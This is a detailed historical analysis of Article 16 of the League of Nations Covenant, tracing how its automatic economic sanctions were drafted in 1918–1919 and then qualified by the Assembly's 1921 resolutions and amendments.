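# Article 16 of the League Covenant and the erosion of automatic sanctions

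## What Article 16 said and how it was drafted, 1918–1919

The League of Nations was the first permanent organisation of states with the general task of preventing war. The victors of the First World War wrote its founding treaty, the Covenant, at the Paris Peace Conference in early 1919, and it came into force on 10 January 1920. Article 16 was its sanctions clause. A member that went to war in breach of its promises had "ipso facto", by that fact alone, wronged every other member, and the others had to cut off its trade and finance immediately. Such sanctions are called automatic because members must apply them once a breach occurs, without first deciding whether to do so. But in October 1921 the members adopted resolutions that left each of them to judge for itself whether a breach had occurred. Drafters of later treaties, from the UN Charter to recent proposals for agreements on AI, have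 also had to decide whether to make sanctions automatic.

The League had two political bodies, the Assembly, where every member sat, and the smaller Council. The Council had permanent seats for the five principal Allied powers (one of which, the United States, never joined) and four seats for members that the Assembly chose. Under Article 5, decisions in either body needed the agreement of every member represented at the meeting, unless the Covenant provided otherwise. A member without a Council seat could sit as a full member whenever the Council discussed something that specially affected that member. *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian, contains these rules with notes on every later amendment.

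### The wars the Covenant forbade

Members kept the right to go to war, but in Articles 12, 13 and 15 they agreed not to do so early in a dispute or against an opponent who had accepted a ruling.

Under Article 12, a member with a serious dispute had to take it either to arbitrators or to the Council. It could not "resort to war", the phrase Article 16 also used to define what triggered sanctions, until three months after the arbitrators' award or the Council's report. The Council had six months to report, so a government that followed the procedure might wait nine months between submitting a dispute and going to war. Article 13 also prohibited war against a member that complied with an arbitral award. Article 15 gave the same protection to a party that complied with a Council report, if the Council had adopted the report unanimously, not counting the parties to the dispute.

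That proviso left a large gap. A single Council member with no stake in the dispute could block agreement, and Article 15(7) then reserved to members "the right to take such action as they shall consider necessary" for right and justice. Once three months had passed, either side could attack lawfully, and Article 16 did not apply. Referring the dispute to the Assembly did not close the gap, because an Assembly report needed the consent of all Council members with no stake in it and of a majority of the other League members.

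Florence Wilson's *Documentary History of the Treaty of Peace* traces the Covenant article by article through the minutes of the Commission on the League of Nations, the conference committee that wrote it. It records that when the Commission's Drafting Committee added Article 15(7), the French delegate Léon Bourgeois objected that the whole idea of obligation had now disappeared and that states would have to conclude separate alliances. Belgium, with French, Serbian and Greek support, had earlier tried to strengthen the Council in the same article. The Greek delegate suggested that a large majority, such as four of the five great powers and three of the four smaller members, might safely bind the parties. The British and Americans did not want any majority to bind the parties.

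### Article 16, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first half of paragraph 1, a member that resorted to war "in disregard of its covenants under Articles 12, 13 or 15" was ipso facto deemed to have committed an act of war against all the other members. The text calls such a member the "covenant-breaking State". A member that refused to arbitrate, or ignored an award without going to war, did not trigger the paragraph.

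The second half sets out the penalty. The other members "hereby undertake immediately" to sever all trade and financial relations with the covenant-breaking State, to forbid all dealings between their own nationals and its nationals, and to prevent dealings between its nationals and those of any other country, "whether a Member of the League or not". The word "hereby" makes the promise complete on signature, so a government that had joined the League had nothing further to agree to when a breach occurred.

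The third measure is by far the most drastic because it requires a navy to stop neutral countries' merchant ships, whereas any government can order its own banks and shipping lines to stop dealing with an aggressor.

Paragraph 2 covers armed force, including navies. It gives the Council a duty "to recommend to the several Governments concerned" what forces each should contribute. Because members were legally free to refuse a recommendation, they were obliged to impose a total embargo but not to contribute troops. The British delegation had asked for the words "to the several Governments concerned". Florence Wilson reports that Lord Robert Cecil, the delegation's leading voice on the Commission, argued in a different debate that the League should not be able to command a state's soldiers "without the consent of that State".

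In paragraph 3 of the article, as given in the United Nations' text of *The Covenant of the League of Nations*, the members promise to help one another limit their losses from an embargo, to support one another in resisting any reprisals the covenant-breaking State aims at one of them, and to let through the troops of members co-operating to protect the Covenant. Troop passage was the only part of the article that caused much argument in the Commission. The Drafting Committee split evenly over it, proposed that members should give passage only "upon the request of the Council", and then withdrew the proposal. Paragraph 4, the last, lets the Council expel a member that has violated "any covenant of the League", a far wider trigger than going to war, if all the other members represented on the Council agree.

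Expulsion therefore has a named decision-maker and a voting rule, as does, more loosely, the recommendation of armed force. The embargo, by far the heaviest obligation in the article, has neither. Paragraph 1 says the offender "shall ipso facto be deemed" to have committed an act of war, but it does not specify who makes the finding of breach, meaning the decision that a violation has happened. The drafters were more specific in Article 15, where a claim that a dispute is purely domestic succeeds only if it "is found by the Council" to be so.

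### Five questions, and an attack taken day by day

The authors of any sanctions clause have to settle five questions:

1. Who finds the breach?
2. What does the finding oblige the other parties to do?
3. When must they do it?
4. With what measures?
5. Who may be excused?

A hypothetical case shows the answers to these questions under a literal reading of Article 16. State A and State B, both League members, dispute a border district. Neither has gone to arbitration or to the Council.

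On day 1, State A's army crosses the border. State A has resorted to war without submitting the dispute, which Article 12 forbids. On the literal reading, nobody needs to rule that a breach has occurred, because the invasion itself changes State A's legal position. By that evening, every other member has a binding duty to embargo State A, even without a vote in Geneva.

On day 2, State C, which buys a third of its coal from State A, would like to wait a few weeks before imposing sanctions, but Article 16 gives it no ground for delay. The duty is immediate and the measures are total from the start, with no gradual escalation and no lighter version for neighbours or poor countries. State C's losses do not exempt it either, though paragraph 3 gives it a claim to help from the other members in bearing them.

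On day 3 State A announces that State B's troops fired first and that its own army is acting in self-defence. The literal reading now becomes harder to apply. The duty depends on who fired first, and although that question presumably has a true answer, no body has the authority to settle it for every member. State C believes State A, while State D believes State B. If D is right, C is breaking the Covenant with every coal train it accepts. If C is right, D is embargoing an innocent member and ought to be embargoing B instead. Each government has to act on its own view, because the duty applies immediately and leaves no time to wait for the others.

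This is close to individual judgment, the rule that each member decides for itself whether there has been a breach, but much of the later argument over Article 16 was about the difference. Read literally, the text means that State C has to form an opinion and is itself in breach if that opinion is wrong, whereas under a rule of individual judgment, C's honest opinion determines its obligations.

On day 5 the Council meets to recommend military measures. Article 5 requires the agreement of every member represented. State A is entitled to sit because the matter affects it. Article 15 excludes the votes of parties to a dispute, but paragraph 2 of Article 16 contains no such rule, so on the strictest reading State A can veto a recommendation of force against itself. If the Council finds a way around the veto and recommends that State E send two cruisers, State E may lawfully send none. The embargo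 does not depend on any of these proceedings and should have been in force since day 1.

On day 10, a freighter from a country outside the League sails for State A's main port with a cargo of oil. Members have promised each other to prevent that trade, and in practice they can do so only by stopping the ship. That may require warships, which members are not obliged to provide.

Article 16 contains no rule for when members may end the embargo and reopen trade, even if State A withdraws its army on day 60.

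State A could instead take the same dispute to the Council and get a report from which one disinterested member dissents. If it then waits three months before sending the same army over the same border, no member owes State B anything under Article 16.

### From "at war" to "an act of war"

The men who devised the embargo in Article 16 had just lived through a war in which the Allies spent four years cutting the Central Powers off from goods and credit. By the end, the Allies were also pooling their own supplies. *A League of Nations* gives the official list of inter-Allied bodies as of September 1918, beginning with the Allied Maritime Transport Council and a Food Council made up of four national food controllers. Cecil had been Britain's minister of blockade. The American drafts of 1918 explicitly prescribe a blockade, but none of them cites the wartime one as a precedent. The common view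 that Article 16 took the blockade as its model is probably right, but it therefore rests on who the drafters were and the vocabulary they used.

An official British committee under the judge Walter Phillimore produced the earliest of the government drafts. 1914-1918-online's *League of Nations* dates its first report to March 1918, three months before the report of Bourgeois's French commission. Phillimore's penalty was blunter than any that followed. A state that went to war without first submitting its dispute "will become ipso facto at war with the other Allied States", in the wording quoted by The Spectator (1928) when British critics were attacking the military side of Article 16 as too strong. If this had become law, such an attack by one ally on another would have put Britain at war without a cabinet decision. The signatories were establishment figures, including the Foreign Office's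 Eyre Crowe and William Tyrrell and its lawyer Cecil Hurst.

President Woodrow Wilson had his adviser Edward House prepare an American version, which the Office of the Historian's *Proposals for a League of Nations* dates to 16 July 1918. *The Paris Peace Conference, 1919* reprints House's text and Wilson's own first draft. Under House's text, a power loses all rights of commerce with the others if "the Delegates determine" that it has refused arbitration or ignored a ruling. If it goes to war without submitting its dispute, or over a dispute it has lost, it loses the same rights and is also blockaded, and that article does not require a finding by the Delegates. Wilson's first draft, from August, kept both articles and added to the blockade a promise "to use any force that may be necessary".

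In the summer of 1918, the Americans assigned a named body to identify less obvious breaches, such as a refusal to arbitrate, but did not assign anyone to determine whether a state had gone to war. The most likely reason is that they thought a war would be obvious, as the German invasion of Belgium had been in August 1914, whereas governments can argue for months over whether a state has really refused to arbitrate.

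Wilson then revised his draft by hand. In the marked-up copy, the Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library's *Draft Covenant*, he crossed out the whole article under which the Delegates declared a breach, so the draft no longer named who would find that one had occurred. The replacement article reads much more like Phillimore's and made war automatic. A power that breaks its covenants "shall thereby ipso facto become at war with all the members of the League", who "shall immediately" impose a complete boycott.

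The wording under which an offender became at war with the members did not last long. The clean version that Wilson laid before the American delegation on 10 January 1919 said instead that the offender "shall thereby ipso facto commit an act of war" with them. The words "be deemed to have committed" came later. Robert Lansing, Wilson's secretary of state, later printed Wilson's version in his memoir, *The Peace Negotiations*. He also printed an undated plan of Cecil's in which the members promise to regard themselves as at war with the offender, so the British and American texts were by then diverging on this point.

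| Text | Effect of going to war in breach | Who finds that breach |
|---|---|---|
| Phillimore Committee, March 1918 | The violator is at war with the others | Nobody |
| House, July 1918 | Members stop all commerce and arrange a blockade | Nobody (the Delegates find other breaches) |
| Wilson's first draft, August 1918 | The same, with any force the blockade needs | Nobody (the Delegates find other breaches) |
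| Wilson's marked-up copy, undated | The violator is at war with all members, who boycott it | Nobody |
| Cecil's plan, undated | Members regard themselves as at war with the violator | Nobody |
| Wilson's draft of 10 January 1919 | The violator commits an act of war; members boycott it | Nobody |
| Covenant, April 1919 | The violator counts as having committed an act of war; members embargo it | Nobody |

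The two formulas have very different legal effects. If an attack puts every member at war, each immediately becomes a belligerent, whether or not its parliament agrees. If the attacker has only committed an act of war, the other members have good legal grounds for declaring war on it but may remain at peace.

The usual explanation for the change is that the US Constitution reserves to Congress the power to declare war, and the timing fits. On 23 December 1918, eighteen days before the clean version appeared, Lansing warned Wilson in *The Secretary of State to President Wilson* that Congress would oppose the planned guarantees on constitutional grounds and out of jealousy for its own powers. A memorandum with the letter argued that a treaty that created a state of war "upon certain contingencies" would be unconstitutional and void. Wilson certainly received the general warning, but it is uncertain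 whether he read the memorandum's argument, which bears directly on "become at war". Lansing recalled enclosing three papers, but Wilson's files contain only one of them, and it is not the memorandum.

Wilson's later testimony does not settle why the wording changed. According to *Treaty of Peace with Germany*, he told senators in August 1919 that critics had complained to him in March that the first published draft did not sufficiently protect Congress's right to decide on peace and war. He said the Commission took up the point again when he returned to Paris. But by March, the phrase "become at war" had been gone from his own text for two months. The constitutional motive is plausible, but Wilson does not give it as his reason in either document.

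If the aim was to protect Congress's powers, the new wording did so only partly, because Congress also regulates foreign commerce. Lansing admitted that his mind was "less clear" on this, but he concluded that a treaty promise to impose an embargo in some future event would also be void. Wilson preferred the boycott to Lansing's alternative, which kept the automatic element but limited it to what Lansing thought a president could do alone. Under Lansing's plan, a breach would automatically cancel every treaty between the offender and the other members, who would break off diplomatic relations "forthwith" and only then exchange views on further measures.

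The US Senate appears to have read Article 16 as binding. Henry Cabot Lodge's majority tried to attach reservations to the treaty. The eleventh, in the text that Austin Community College reproduces, would have let the United States decide for itself whether nationals of a covenant-breaking state who lived outside that state could keep trading with Americans. Senators would have had little reason to write this reservation if they had regarded the clause as optional.

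### What changed in the Commission

The Commission worked from a text that Hurst and his American counterpart, David Hunter Miller, had prepared together, rather than directly from Wilson's January draft, according to The Spectator's *The League of Nations*, a review of Miller's history of the drafting. Hurst had therefore helped to write both Phillimore's provision for automatic war and the text on which the Covenant was based. Florence Wilson found only minor changes between the sanctions article of the original draft and the final Article 16, which suggests that the lawyers had written most of the wording before the delegates met.

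Wilson's January draft bound members to use "any force that may be necessary" for a blockade. The finished Covenant dropped this promise, which left paragraph 2's recommendation as the only provision for armed force. It also dropped the Council's power to advise that smaller members "be excused" from contributing troops. That exemption was unnecessary once force was voluntary, but members had no equivalent relief from the compulsory embargo. The January draft would also have set off the boycott for any breach of the promises about disputes, including a refusal to arbitrate, while the Covenant limited the trigger to a resort to war.

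France, by contrast, wanted stronger sanctions and won two changes. At its request, the Commission extended the sanctions to wars in breach of Articles 13 and 15. The draft also required members to prevent an offender's dealings with third countries "so far as possible". The French objected to that phrase and the Commission deleted it, which obliged members to prevent such dealings rather than only try to.

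### How automatic the drafters meant it to be

There is strong evidence that the economic duty was meant to be automatic. "Ipso facto" appears from the Phillimore draft through Wilson's later drafts to the final text, and "immediately" appears from Wilson's marked-up copy onward. Wilson deleted a procedure for declaring breaches, and the Commission deleted the one phrase that would have let a member plead difficulty. Wilson's brother-in-law, Stockton Axson, recalled that as early as the autumn of 1914 Wilson had said that a nation which broke the common agreement should bring punishment on itself "automatically".

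The evidence on military action points just as firmly the other way. The French wanted a permanent organisation to prepare naval and military measures and make them "immediately operative in all cases of emergency", and they pressed for it until the conference's plenary session rejected it on 28 April 1919. Britain and the United States would not let even a large majority of the Council bind a party to a dispute. It is hard to believe that the same governments meant to commit their armies to act on an outbreak of fighting without deciding for themselves.

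The drafting record contains little about the hard case, a breach that the accused state denies. France proposed that the planned international court should rule on the interpretation of the Covenant. The British and Italian delegations preferred to leave such questions to the Council, "who applied the Covenant", and the court never received the power. Those two delegations, at least, seem to have assumed that the Council would settle disagreements over what the Covenant meant, but Article 16 contains no such provision. A Council ruling would also have needed unanimity, quite possibly including the vote of the accused.

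The gap might not have troubled the drafters because the test in Article 12 is largely a matter of dates. It asks whether the state submitted its dispute and whether it waited three months after the report, which can be settled without deciding whose cause was just or who was the real aggressor. The test works well for a war that begins with a declaration and an invasion, as the First World War did, but badly when the attacker denies that its operations are a war, and the Covenant does not define "resort to war".

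## The debate of 1920–1921 and the nineteen resolutions

The Covenant had been in force for less than seven months when the Council first asked how Article 16 would be carried out. On 3 August 1920, at San Sebastián in Spain, the Italian statesman Tommaso Tittoni read the Council a report on the "economic weapon", the League's usual name for the embargo. He summarised what the penalties would involve and recommended drawing up rules at once for both the League and its individual members. The Council then asked the Assembly, due to meet for the first time that autumn, to consider "the measures necessary to ensure the application of Article 16". Amos E. Taylor's *Economic Sanctions and International Security* (1925), a law review article, traces the debate from there through the League's printed records, often speaker by speaker.

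The Council's request took for granted that members wanted to apply the article and lacked only a method. The Scandinavian governments had a more basic worry and had already proposed an amendment. If an embargo "might entail serious danger" for a member, it could ask the Council for leave to keep up some of its dealings with the covenant-breaking State, and the Council would decide how much. The Swedish government explained the danger. If a small state joined a blockade of a great power next door, the great power might occupy it to protect the economic interests that the blockade threatened. (One of Taylor's footnotes dates the amendment to early 1921, but it cites the records of the First Assembly, which met in late 1920, so the earlier year is almost certainly right.)

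The First Assembly referred Article 16 to its Sixth Committee, which passed it to a subcommittee under Robert Cecil. Cecil had negotiated for Britain in Paris but represented South Africa at Geneva. The other members came from Sweden, Switzerland, Romania and Yugoslavia. No great power had a seat, and Taylor thought the group sympathetic to the Scandinavian proposal. On 27 November 1920 Cecil suggested to the Sixth Committee that an expert body should work out how to protect countries for which blockading a neighbour would be gravely dangerous. Two days later the subcommittee asked for such a body in a resolution, archived as *Use of Blockade as the Economic Weapon of the League* (League of Nations, 1920). But under the resolution, the new body's task was to bring Article 16 "into full effect", which was different from protecting those countries and might well conflict with it.

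The Assembly agreed on 10 December, and the Council appointed an eight-member International Blockade Committee (some sources call it a Commission). Its members were the Council's four permanent members, Britain, France, Italy and Japan, along with Cuba, Norway, Spain and Switzerland. Norway, Spain and Switzerland had been neutral in the war. In February and March 1921 the League's Secretary-General wrote to all League members to ask how they interpreted Articles 12 to 17 and what they could report about the blockade of Germany.

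The Blockade Committee sat from 22 to 29 August 1921. *Summary of the Work of the League of Nations* (1922), published by the League of Nations Union, a British campaigning society, lists the Committee's main questions: under what conditions members should apply sanctions, who decides that sanctions are needed, when the measures should start and who should start them, and how to carry them out. The Scandinavian amendment had already raised the question of who may be excused, which is not on the list. The Committee's report went to the Third Committee of the Second Assembly, which warned that Article 16 "has established a new system of law" whose novelty caused many difficulties. The Assembly adopted nineteen resolutions on 4 October 1921 and, by the official dating, a set of amendments to the article the next day.

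### Small neighbours and an absent great power

Taylor remarks that the absence of two of the most nearly self-sufficient states, presumably the United States and Russia, added to the difficulties. The American absence became formal on 25 August 1921, the fourth day of the Blockade Committee's session, when American and German envoys signed a separate peace in Berlin. The U.S. Department of State's notes to the Covenant quote the treaty's clause that neither the Covenant nor any action by the League would bind the United States without its express consent.

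American absence from the League mattered because Article 16 obliged members to stop an offender's trade with non-members too. The French had removed the qualification "so far as possible" from this obligation in 1919. The navies that would have to enforce it, above all Britain's, now faced the prospect of stopping American merchant ships. If they let the ships through, members would lose their own trade with the offender to American competitors. Taylor thought that the Blockade Committee had passed rather lightly over the problem and that members could hope at best for passive co-operation from the large states outside the League. Resolution 17 asks only that "efforts" be made to reach arrangements with non-members, which in substance restored the qualification the French had removed.

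A leaky embargo was the worst case for small countries next to a possible offender. They would lose much of their trade and risk reprisals while the aggressor bought what it needed overseas. Switzerland, the Netherlands and the Scandinavian countries had already spent one war beside a blockaded Germany. Together they supplied two of the five members of Cecil's subcommittee, two of the eight on the Blockade Committee, and several of the most effective speakers in the debates of 1921.

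### Whether a breach puts the members at war

In committee Cecil insisted on the difference between an act of war, the Covenant's phrase, and a state of war. He argued that the offender's action could not by itself create a state of war, but entitled the other members to resort to acts of war or declare that a state of war existed, if they chose. Max Huber, a Swiss lawyer whom the League elected that September to its new Permanent Court of International Justice, went further, saying that nobody could read Article 16 as creating war automatically, because the League should never create a state of war. Taylor records general support for Huber.

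Huber argued from what a peace organisation ought to do. The wording of Article 16 supported him, but his argument would have been weak if the article had still read "become at war", as in Wilson's marked-up draft. Resolution 3 adopts Cecil's position and adds that the League should try, "at least at the outset", to avoid war and to restore peace by economic pressure.

The resolution does not mention the legal difficulty this created for stopping neutral ships. Under the ordinary law of the time, a navy could stop neutral merchant ships on the high seas only if its government was at war. Great powers had sometimes imposed a "pacific blockade" on a weaker state without declaring war, but Taylor did not regard this as a close precedent for sanctions that might be applied to a state of any size. A member that stayed at peace therefore had doubtful authority to stop an American freighter on its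 way to the offender, even though Article 16 clearly required it to. Resolution 18 allowed members to set up an effective blockade of the offender's coast "in special circumstances" and entrust it to some of their number, but the Assembly did not explain what legal rights those navies would have against states outside the League.

### Who finds the breach

The delegates openly disagreed on this point. Carlo Schanzer of Italy and Edvard Beneš, the Czechoslovak foreign minister, were among those who argued that it would be dangerous for each state to decide for itself when to begin a blockade. One danger is that members would embargo opposite sides, as State C and State D might in the border war described earlier. Beneš concluded that only the Council had authority to decide that a breach had taken place, and that it could then order the members to apply the penalties.

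The Dutch delegate insisted that each state should be free to judge for itself, and Britain's H. A. L. Fisher and Cecil supported him. But Cecil added that once the Council, or the Assembly if it was sitting, had told members that the obligation had arisen, each had a moral duty to act in close co-operation with the rest. Japan's delegate, Oka, wanted to safeguard each sovereign state's right to decide, but he also thought it essential to centralise executive decisions in the Council so that members would act together. He does not seem to have explained what should happen if a state decided against the Council.

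In a memorandum, the Secretary-General had leaned towards the Dutch side. He placed the primary responsibility on each government to act through its own national machinery, and explicitly rejected arrangements by a single international authority. But he was discussing how to carry out an embargo, and a government can run its own customs service even if someone else decides whether there has been a breach.

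Beneš had the better answer to the problem of confusion, but his rule was weakened by the Covenant's requirement that Council decisions normally be unanimous. If no member had to impose sanctions until the Council had found a breach, one friend of the attacker on the Council could release the whole League by voting no. Under the Dutch rule of individual judgment, that government's dissent would release only itself. If the Council did agree, however, Beneš's rule would bind reluctant members whom the Dutch rule left free. The choice between the two rules therefore depended largely on how often one expected the Council to be unanimous about a war. Beneš's rule also had little support in the text, since Article 16 gives the Council no power to order an embargo.

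In Paris, Britain and Italy had both wanted the Council, rather than a court, to interpret the Covenant. Italy still favoured the Council in these debates, but Britain no longer did. The most likely explanation is that Britain would have supplied most of the ships for a blockade, and a Council order to impose one had become much riskier for it without the United States. This is a guess, because Taylor does not quote Fisher's reasons.

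The supporters of individual judgment also had the stronger committee men. Harold Temperley's *The Second Year of the League* (1922), an account of the 1921 Assembly, describes Cecil's influence in committees as "all-pervading" and says that Fisher also did his best work there. Beneš did not speak once in the full Assembly that year. The Chinese diplomat Wellington Koo, then chairing the Council, had opened the session by assuring delegates that the League was no "superstate" and did not seek to bind its members against their will. The Dutch view won and became the first half of resolution 4.

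### Exemptions for exposed states

The Scandinavian amendment would have let the Council excuse an endangered member from part of the embargo, with no time limit. The Blockade Committee similarly reported, "somewhat vaguely" in Taylor's description, that the Council should undertake to grant exemptions to certain states.

The Assembly refused to accept any reservation that let particular states license trade with the offender. Taylor thought such a reservation was bound to "open the flood-gates". The fear was reasonable, because once one country's merchants have permission to sell, merchants in the next country will ask their government for the same, and each permission makes the remaining sacrifices less useful.

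The Belgian delegate Prosper Poullet found the compromise, which became resolution 9. All states "must be treated alike", with two reservations. The Council could recommend special measures to certain states, and some states could postpone all or part of the embargo, but only so far as this helped the common plan succeed or limited the losses the embargo would cause particular members.

Poullet had replaced an exemption with a delay, which is stricter in principle because a member that postpones the embargo must still impose it later. But resolution 9 sets no limit on how long a postponement may last. It also does not make clear who grants one, since the only wording is "if it is thought desirable". The second ground is also very broad, because almost any embargo causes losses that a postponement would reduce. The exposed states had asked for relief from military danger, which resolution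 9 does not mention, and received relief that they could justify on commercial grounds alone. The League of Nations Union thought that the power to postpone went far towards meeting their wishes.

### Residence or nationality

The ban in Article 16 on dealings between "nationals" followed Allied practice in the war. A French decree of 27 September 1914 had made nationality the test of enemy trade, and Britain followed a year later with blacklists. The Allies did this because a test based on residence would have missed German merchants in neutral countries, who could shift credits and buy goods for Germany as easily as merchants in Hamburg.

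Giuseppe Motta of Switzerland replied that the break had to be between territories rather than persons. Fifteen percent of people in Switzerland were foreigners. If one of their home countries broke the Covenant, Article 16 as written would require the Swiss to stop dealing with neighbours and employees from that country, which would cause an economic war inside Switzerland.

The Assembly sided with Motta. Resolution 13 made residence the test, "and not nationality", and the 1921 amendment replaced "nationals" with a reference to people living in each territory. The French delegates, whose main speaker was Senator Reynald, continued to argue that the original wording was essential to stopping enemy trade. Taylor writes as if they had won a combined test of residence and nationality in the same session, but the official notes show only residence in the 1921 text. A replacement amendment of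 1924 restored nationality as an optional addition.

### Who sets the starting date

The Blockade Committee had proposed that the Council "fix" the date on which the embargo would begin. The Assembly changed this, and under resolution 8 the Council only recommends a date and notifies members of it. One reason, according to Taylor, is that a neighbour of the offender might need to take special measures at once, and a fixed date could have hindered it.

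That reason supports letting members start the embargo early, but not letting them start late, which the new verb also allowed. A rule that the embargo must begin no later than the Council's date would have protected the neighbour just as well. The broader explanation is that delegates had decided to confine the Council to recommendations throughout. They had left each member to decide whether a breach had occurred, so they could hardly have let the Council impose a date on a government that had found no breach.

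### What governments could do without a new law

Article 16 committed League members to act "immediately", but the replies to the Secretary-General's letters showed that many governments could not. Taylor found that the necessary measures depended on special legislation in most countries.

Although French delegates were defending the strict test of nationality, France replied that a general ban on imports and exports, or the seizure of goods, would need an act of parliament. The government could prohibit only certain classes of goods by decree.

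The Swedish government could suspend railway traffic with any country and, in exceptional circumstances, prohibit imports and exports. It needed special legislation to forbid shipping trade between Swedish and foreign ports, and how much it could do immediately in a given case remained uncertain. The Dutch sent a long memorandum on the powers of the Queen. The validity of Dutch measures depended on the circumstances and was limited in time, and executive action was subject to further restrictions. The Swiss expected no special difficulty in cutting communications, since their government in effect controlled almost all of them. Finland was the most confident and said that its government could act without first consulting parliament.

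The replies show that the difficulty Lansing had raised about Congress also arose under other constitutions. A government can promise in a treaty to act at once, but if its customs officers have no legal power to stop shipments, goods will keep going through until parliament meets.

The Assembly responded with Resolution 19, which said the Council "shall urge" members to prepare, above all by passing laws, to enforce the measures "at short notice". This did more than any other resolution to make the embargo more automatic in practice, but it called only for encouragement. The Assembly set no deadline for the laws, provided no model law and did not ask members to report on their progress.

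### The text against the five questions

The Evening Post of New Zealand reprinted all nineteen resolutions in *Economic Sanctions* (1935), while League members were applying sanctions to Italy. The resolutions set out a procedure that is almost entirely absent from Article 16.

The procedure begins with the Secretary-General, who must notify the Council at once of a breach or the danger of one. Any member may also refer a case to the Council. The Council meets as soon as possible and summons the parties, the offender's neighbours, its main trading partners and any other state whose help would be especially valuable. If the Council is of the opinion that there has been a breach, it immediately sends its minutes and reasons to every member, with "an invitation to take action accordingly". A technical committee, which may include representatives of the states most affected, can then help the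 Council run the embargo.

Resolution 4 gives every member the "duty" of judging independently whether another state has broken the Covenant. But the Covenant's express terms also require members to fulfil their duties under Article 16, and under the resolution they "cannot neglect them without breach of their treaty obligations".

Together, the two sentences let a member decide whether there has been a breach, but not whether to respond to one. A government that agrees State A broke the Covenant cannot then refuse to join the embargo because of the expense. The word "duty" in the first sentence also suggests that a member may not avoid its obligations by refusing to decide whether a breach occurred.

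The harder case is a government that denies that an obvious invasion is a breach. The Assembly did not require members to judge in good faith or to give reasons for disagreeing with the Council. Such a government may still be violating Article 16, because nothing in resolution 4 makes a member's own conclusion legally final, but no body has authority to rule that the conclusion was wrong. The remaining pressure is embarrassment, since under resolution 6 the Council gives its own view "the fullest publicity", and this leaves members with roughly the moral duty that Cecil had in mind.

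The resolutions change the sanctions as much as they change the finding of a breach. Under resolution 10 the Council recommends a plan for joint action in each case, because nobody can settle the details beforehand. Members may begin their diplomatic break by withdrawing only the heads of their missions. Consuls may be able to stay, and humanitarian contacts continue. Under resolution 14 members may tighten the pressure if the embargo drags on, but they may cut off the civilian population's food only if the other available measures are "clearly inadequate". A literal reading of Article 16 would have stopped food shipments on the first day. In *The Economic Weapon*, the historian Nicholas Mulder identifies peacetime pressure on civilians as the new feature of League sanctions, and resolution 14 is an early attempt to limit that pressure.

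The border war from the previous section would now run differently. State A invades State B on day 1, and the Secretary-General notifies the Council. The Council meets on day 5, with States A and B and State A's coal customer, State C, attending. Suppose it concludes that State A has broken the Covenant and recommends an embargo from day 20, starting with arms and loans. State D need not wait and can cut off all trade on day 6. State C can keep buying coal in two ways. It can accept State A's claim of self-defence and find no breach, in which case it considers itself under no obligation. Or it can acknowledge a breach and ask to postpone the coal part of the embargo to limit its losses. When State A withdraws its army on day 60, there is still no rule for ending the sanctions, because the Assembly did not supply one.

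| Question | Article 16 as written | 1921 resolutions | 1921 amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the breach? | Nobody named | Each member for itself; the Council may publish its view | The Council gives an opinion |
| What must members do? | Impose an embargo; force is optional | The same, for a member that finds a breach | The same |
| When? | Immediately | On a date that the Council recommends | "Immediately", but the Council recommends a date |
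| With what measures? | An end to all trade, finance and personal dealings | A recommended plan, which members may tighten later | An end to all trade and finance, and to dealings between residents |
| Who may be excused? | Nobody | Some states may postpone, with no stated limit | The Council may postpone for particular members, for a specified period |

Yugoslavia, which had sat on Cecil's subcommittee, had sent troops into Albania. On 7 November 1921, within five weeks of the vote, the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, asked the Council to meet and consider measures under Article 16. According to the League of Nations Union, the Yugoslav currency fell, a planned loan in London ran into trouble, and Yugoslav delegates arrived in Paris, accepted the disputed frontier and promised to withdraw. Fisher then dropped the request. The threat had worked before any member needed to find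 a breach or stop a shipment. This is good evidence that the economic weapon could frighten a small state that hoped to borrow in London, but it doesn't show how resolution 4 would work against a state that did not back down.

### What the amendments would have added

The amendments were meant to write parts of this scheme into the Covenant. They also contained an important rule, missing from the resolutions, that the Council would not count the votes of the members accused of going to war or of the members they attacked when it considered whether there had been a breach. This would have prevented an invader from vetoing Council action against itself.

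The amendment says that it is for the Council "to give an opinion" on the breach. This is consistent with resolution 4, under which each member decides, if "opinion" has its usual legal sense. Article 14 of the Covenant lets the Permanent Court give an "advisory opinion", which does not bind the body that asks for it. The Assembly also chose weaker wording than the "found by the Council" of Article 15. The Council would therefore give its opinion first, without the combatants' votes, and every other member would then decide.

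George A. Finch's *Proposed Amendments to the Covenant of the League of Nations* (1922), a comment in an American law journal, describes a much larger change, in which the new text replaces the whole of Article 16 and the paragraphs on armed force and mutual support disappear. The official notes, however, place the new wording under paragraph 1 and leave the other paragraphs standing. The Assembly also voted in 1925 to delete three words from the paragraph on armed force, which would have made no sense if it had already proposed to remove the whole paragraph. Finch seems to have mistaken the replacement of paragraph 1 for a replacement of the entire article.

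The amendments needed ratification by every state on the Council at the time of the vote and by a majority of the Assembly's members, and they never came into force. Under Resolution 1, until the amendments took effect, they and the resolutions were to serve as "rules for guidance", which the Assembly recommended "as a provisional measure". In January 1922, according to the League of Nations' *Monthly Summary* for that month, the Council agreed to follow the rules that concerned its own work and asked the members for their views on the rest. As a mere recommendation, the new voting rule could not take away a vote that Article 5 gave to every member at the meeting, so an accused state could presumably have insisted on voting.

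### Departure or clarification

Taylor calls the resolutions "interpretative and qualifying", which leaves open whether the Assembly explained what Article 16 already meant or weakened the article.

There is a good case that the resolutions clarified the Covenant on who decides whether a breach has occurred. Where a treaty provides no judge, each party ordinarily has to interpret its own obligations. The governments had refused to let a Council majority bind even the parties to a dispute, so they can hardly have meant the Covenant's silence on this point to let the Council order every member into an embargo. Resolutions 5 to 8 even gave the Council a larger role than the Covenant had. The League of Nations Union said the changes strengthened the Council's "power and initiative" without impairing the members' sovereignty.

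Under the literal text of Article 16, a member that wrongly found no breach was itself breaking the Covenant. Resolution 4 did not reverse this and barely changed the legal position, but it made defiance easier to defend, because such a member could now cite a text, adopted by the whole Assembly, under which the decision was its own to make.

The Assembly's answer on the state of war was also a clarification, and it had a firmer basis in the text because the Covenant already used the phrase "act of war".

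The other changes have much less basis in the original article. It requires members to "immediately" sever "all trade or financial relations", while the resolutions let the Council recommend a date and allow a plan that starts with milder measures and leaves food for later. Paragraph 3 does not justify the postponements in resolution 9 either, since it provides for helping members with their losses, not for releasing them from the embargo.

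The Assembly's conduct supports this division. It proposed amendments on residence, the starting date and postponement, which suggests that delegates knew the existing text did not allow what they wanted. It proposed no amendment to say that each member decides for itself or that a breach does not create a state of war, apparently because it thought the text already settled both points.

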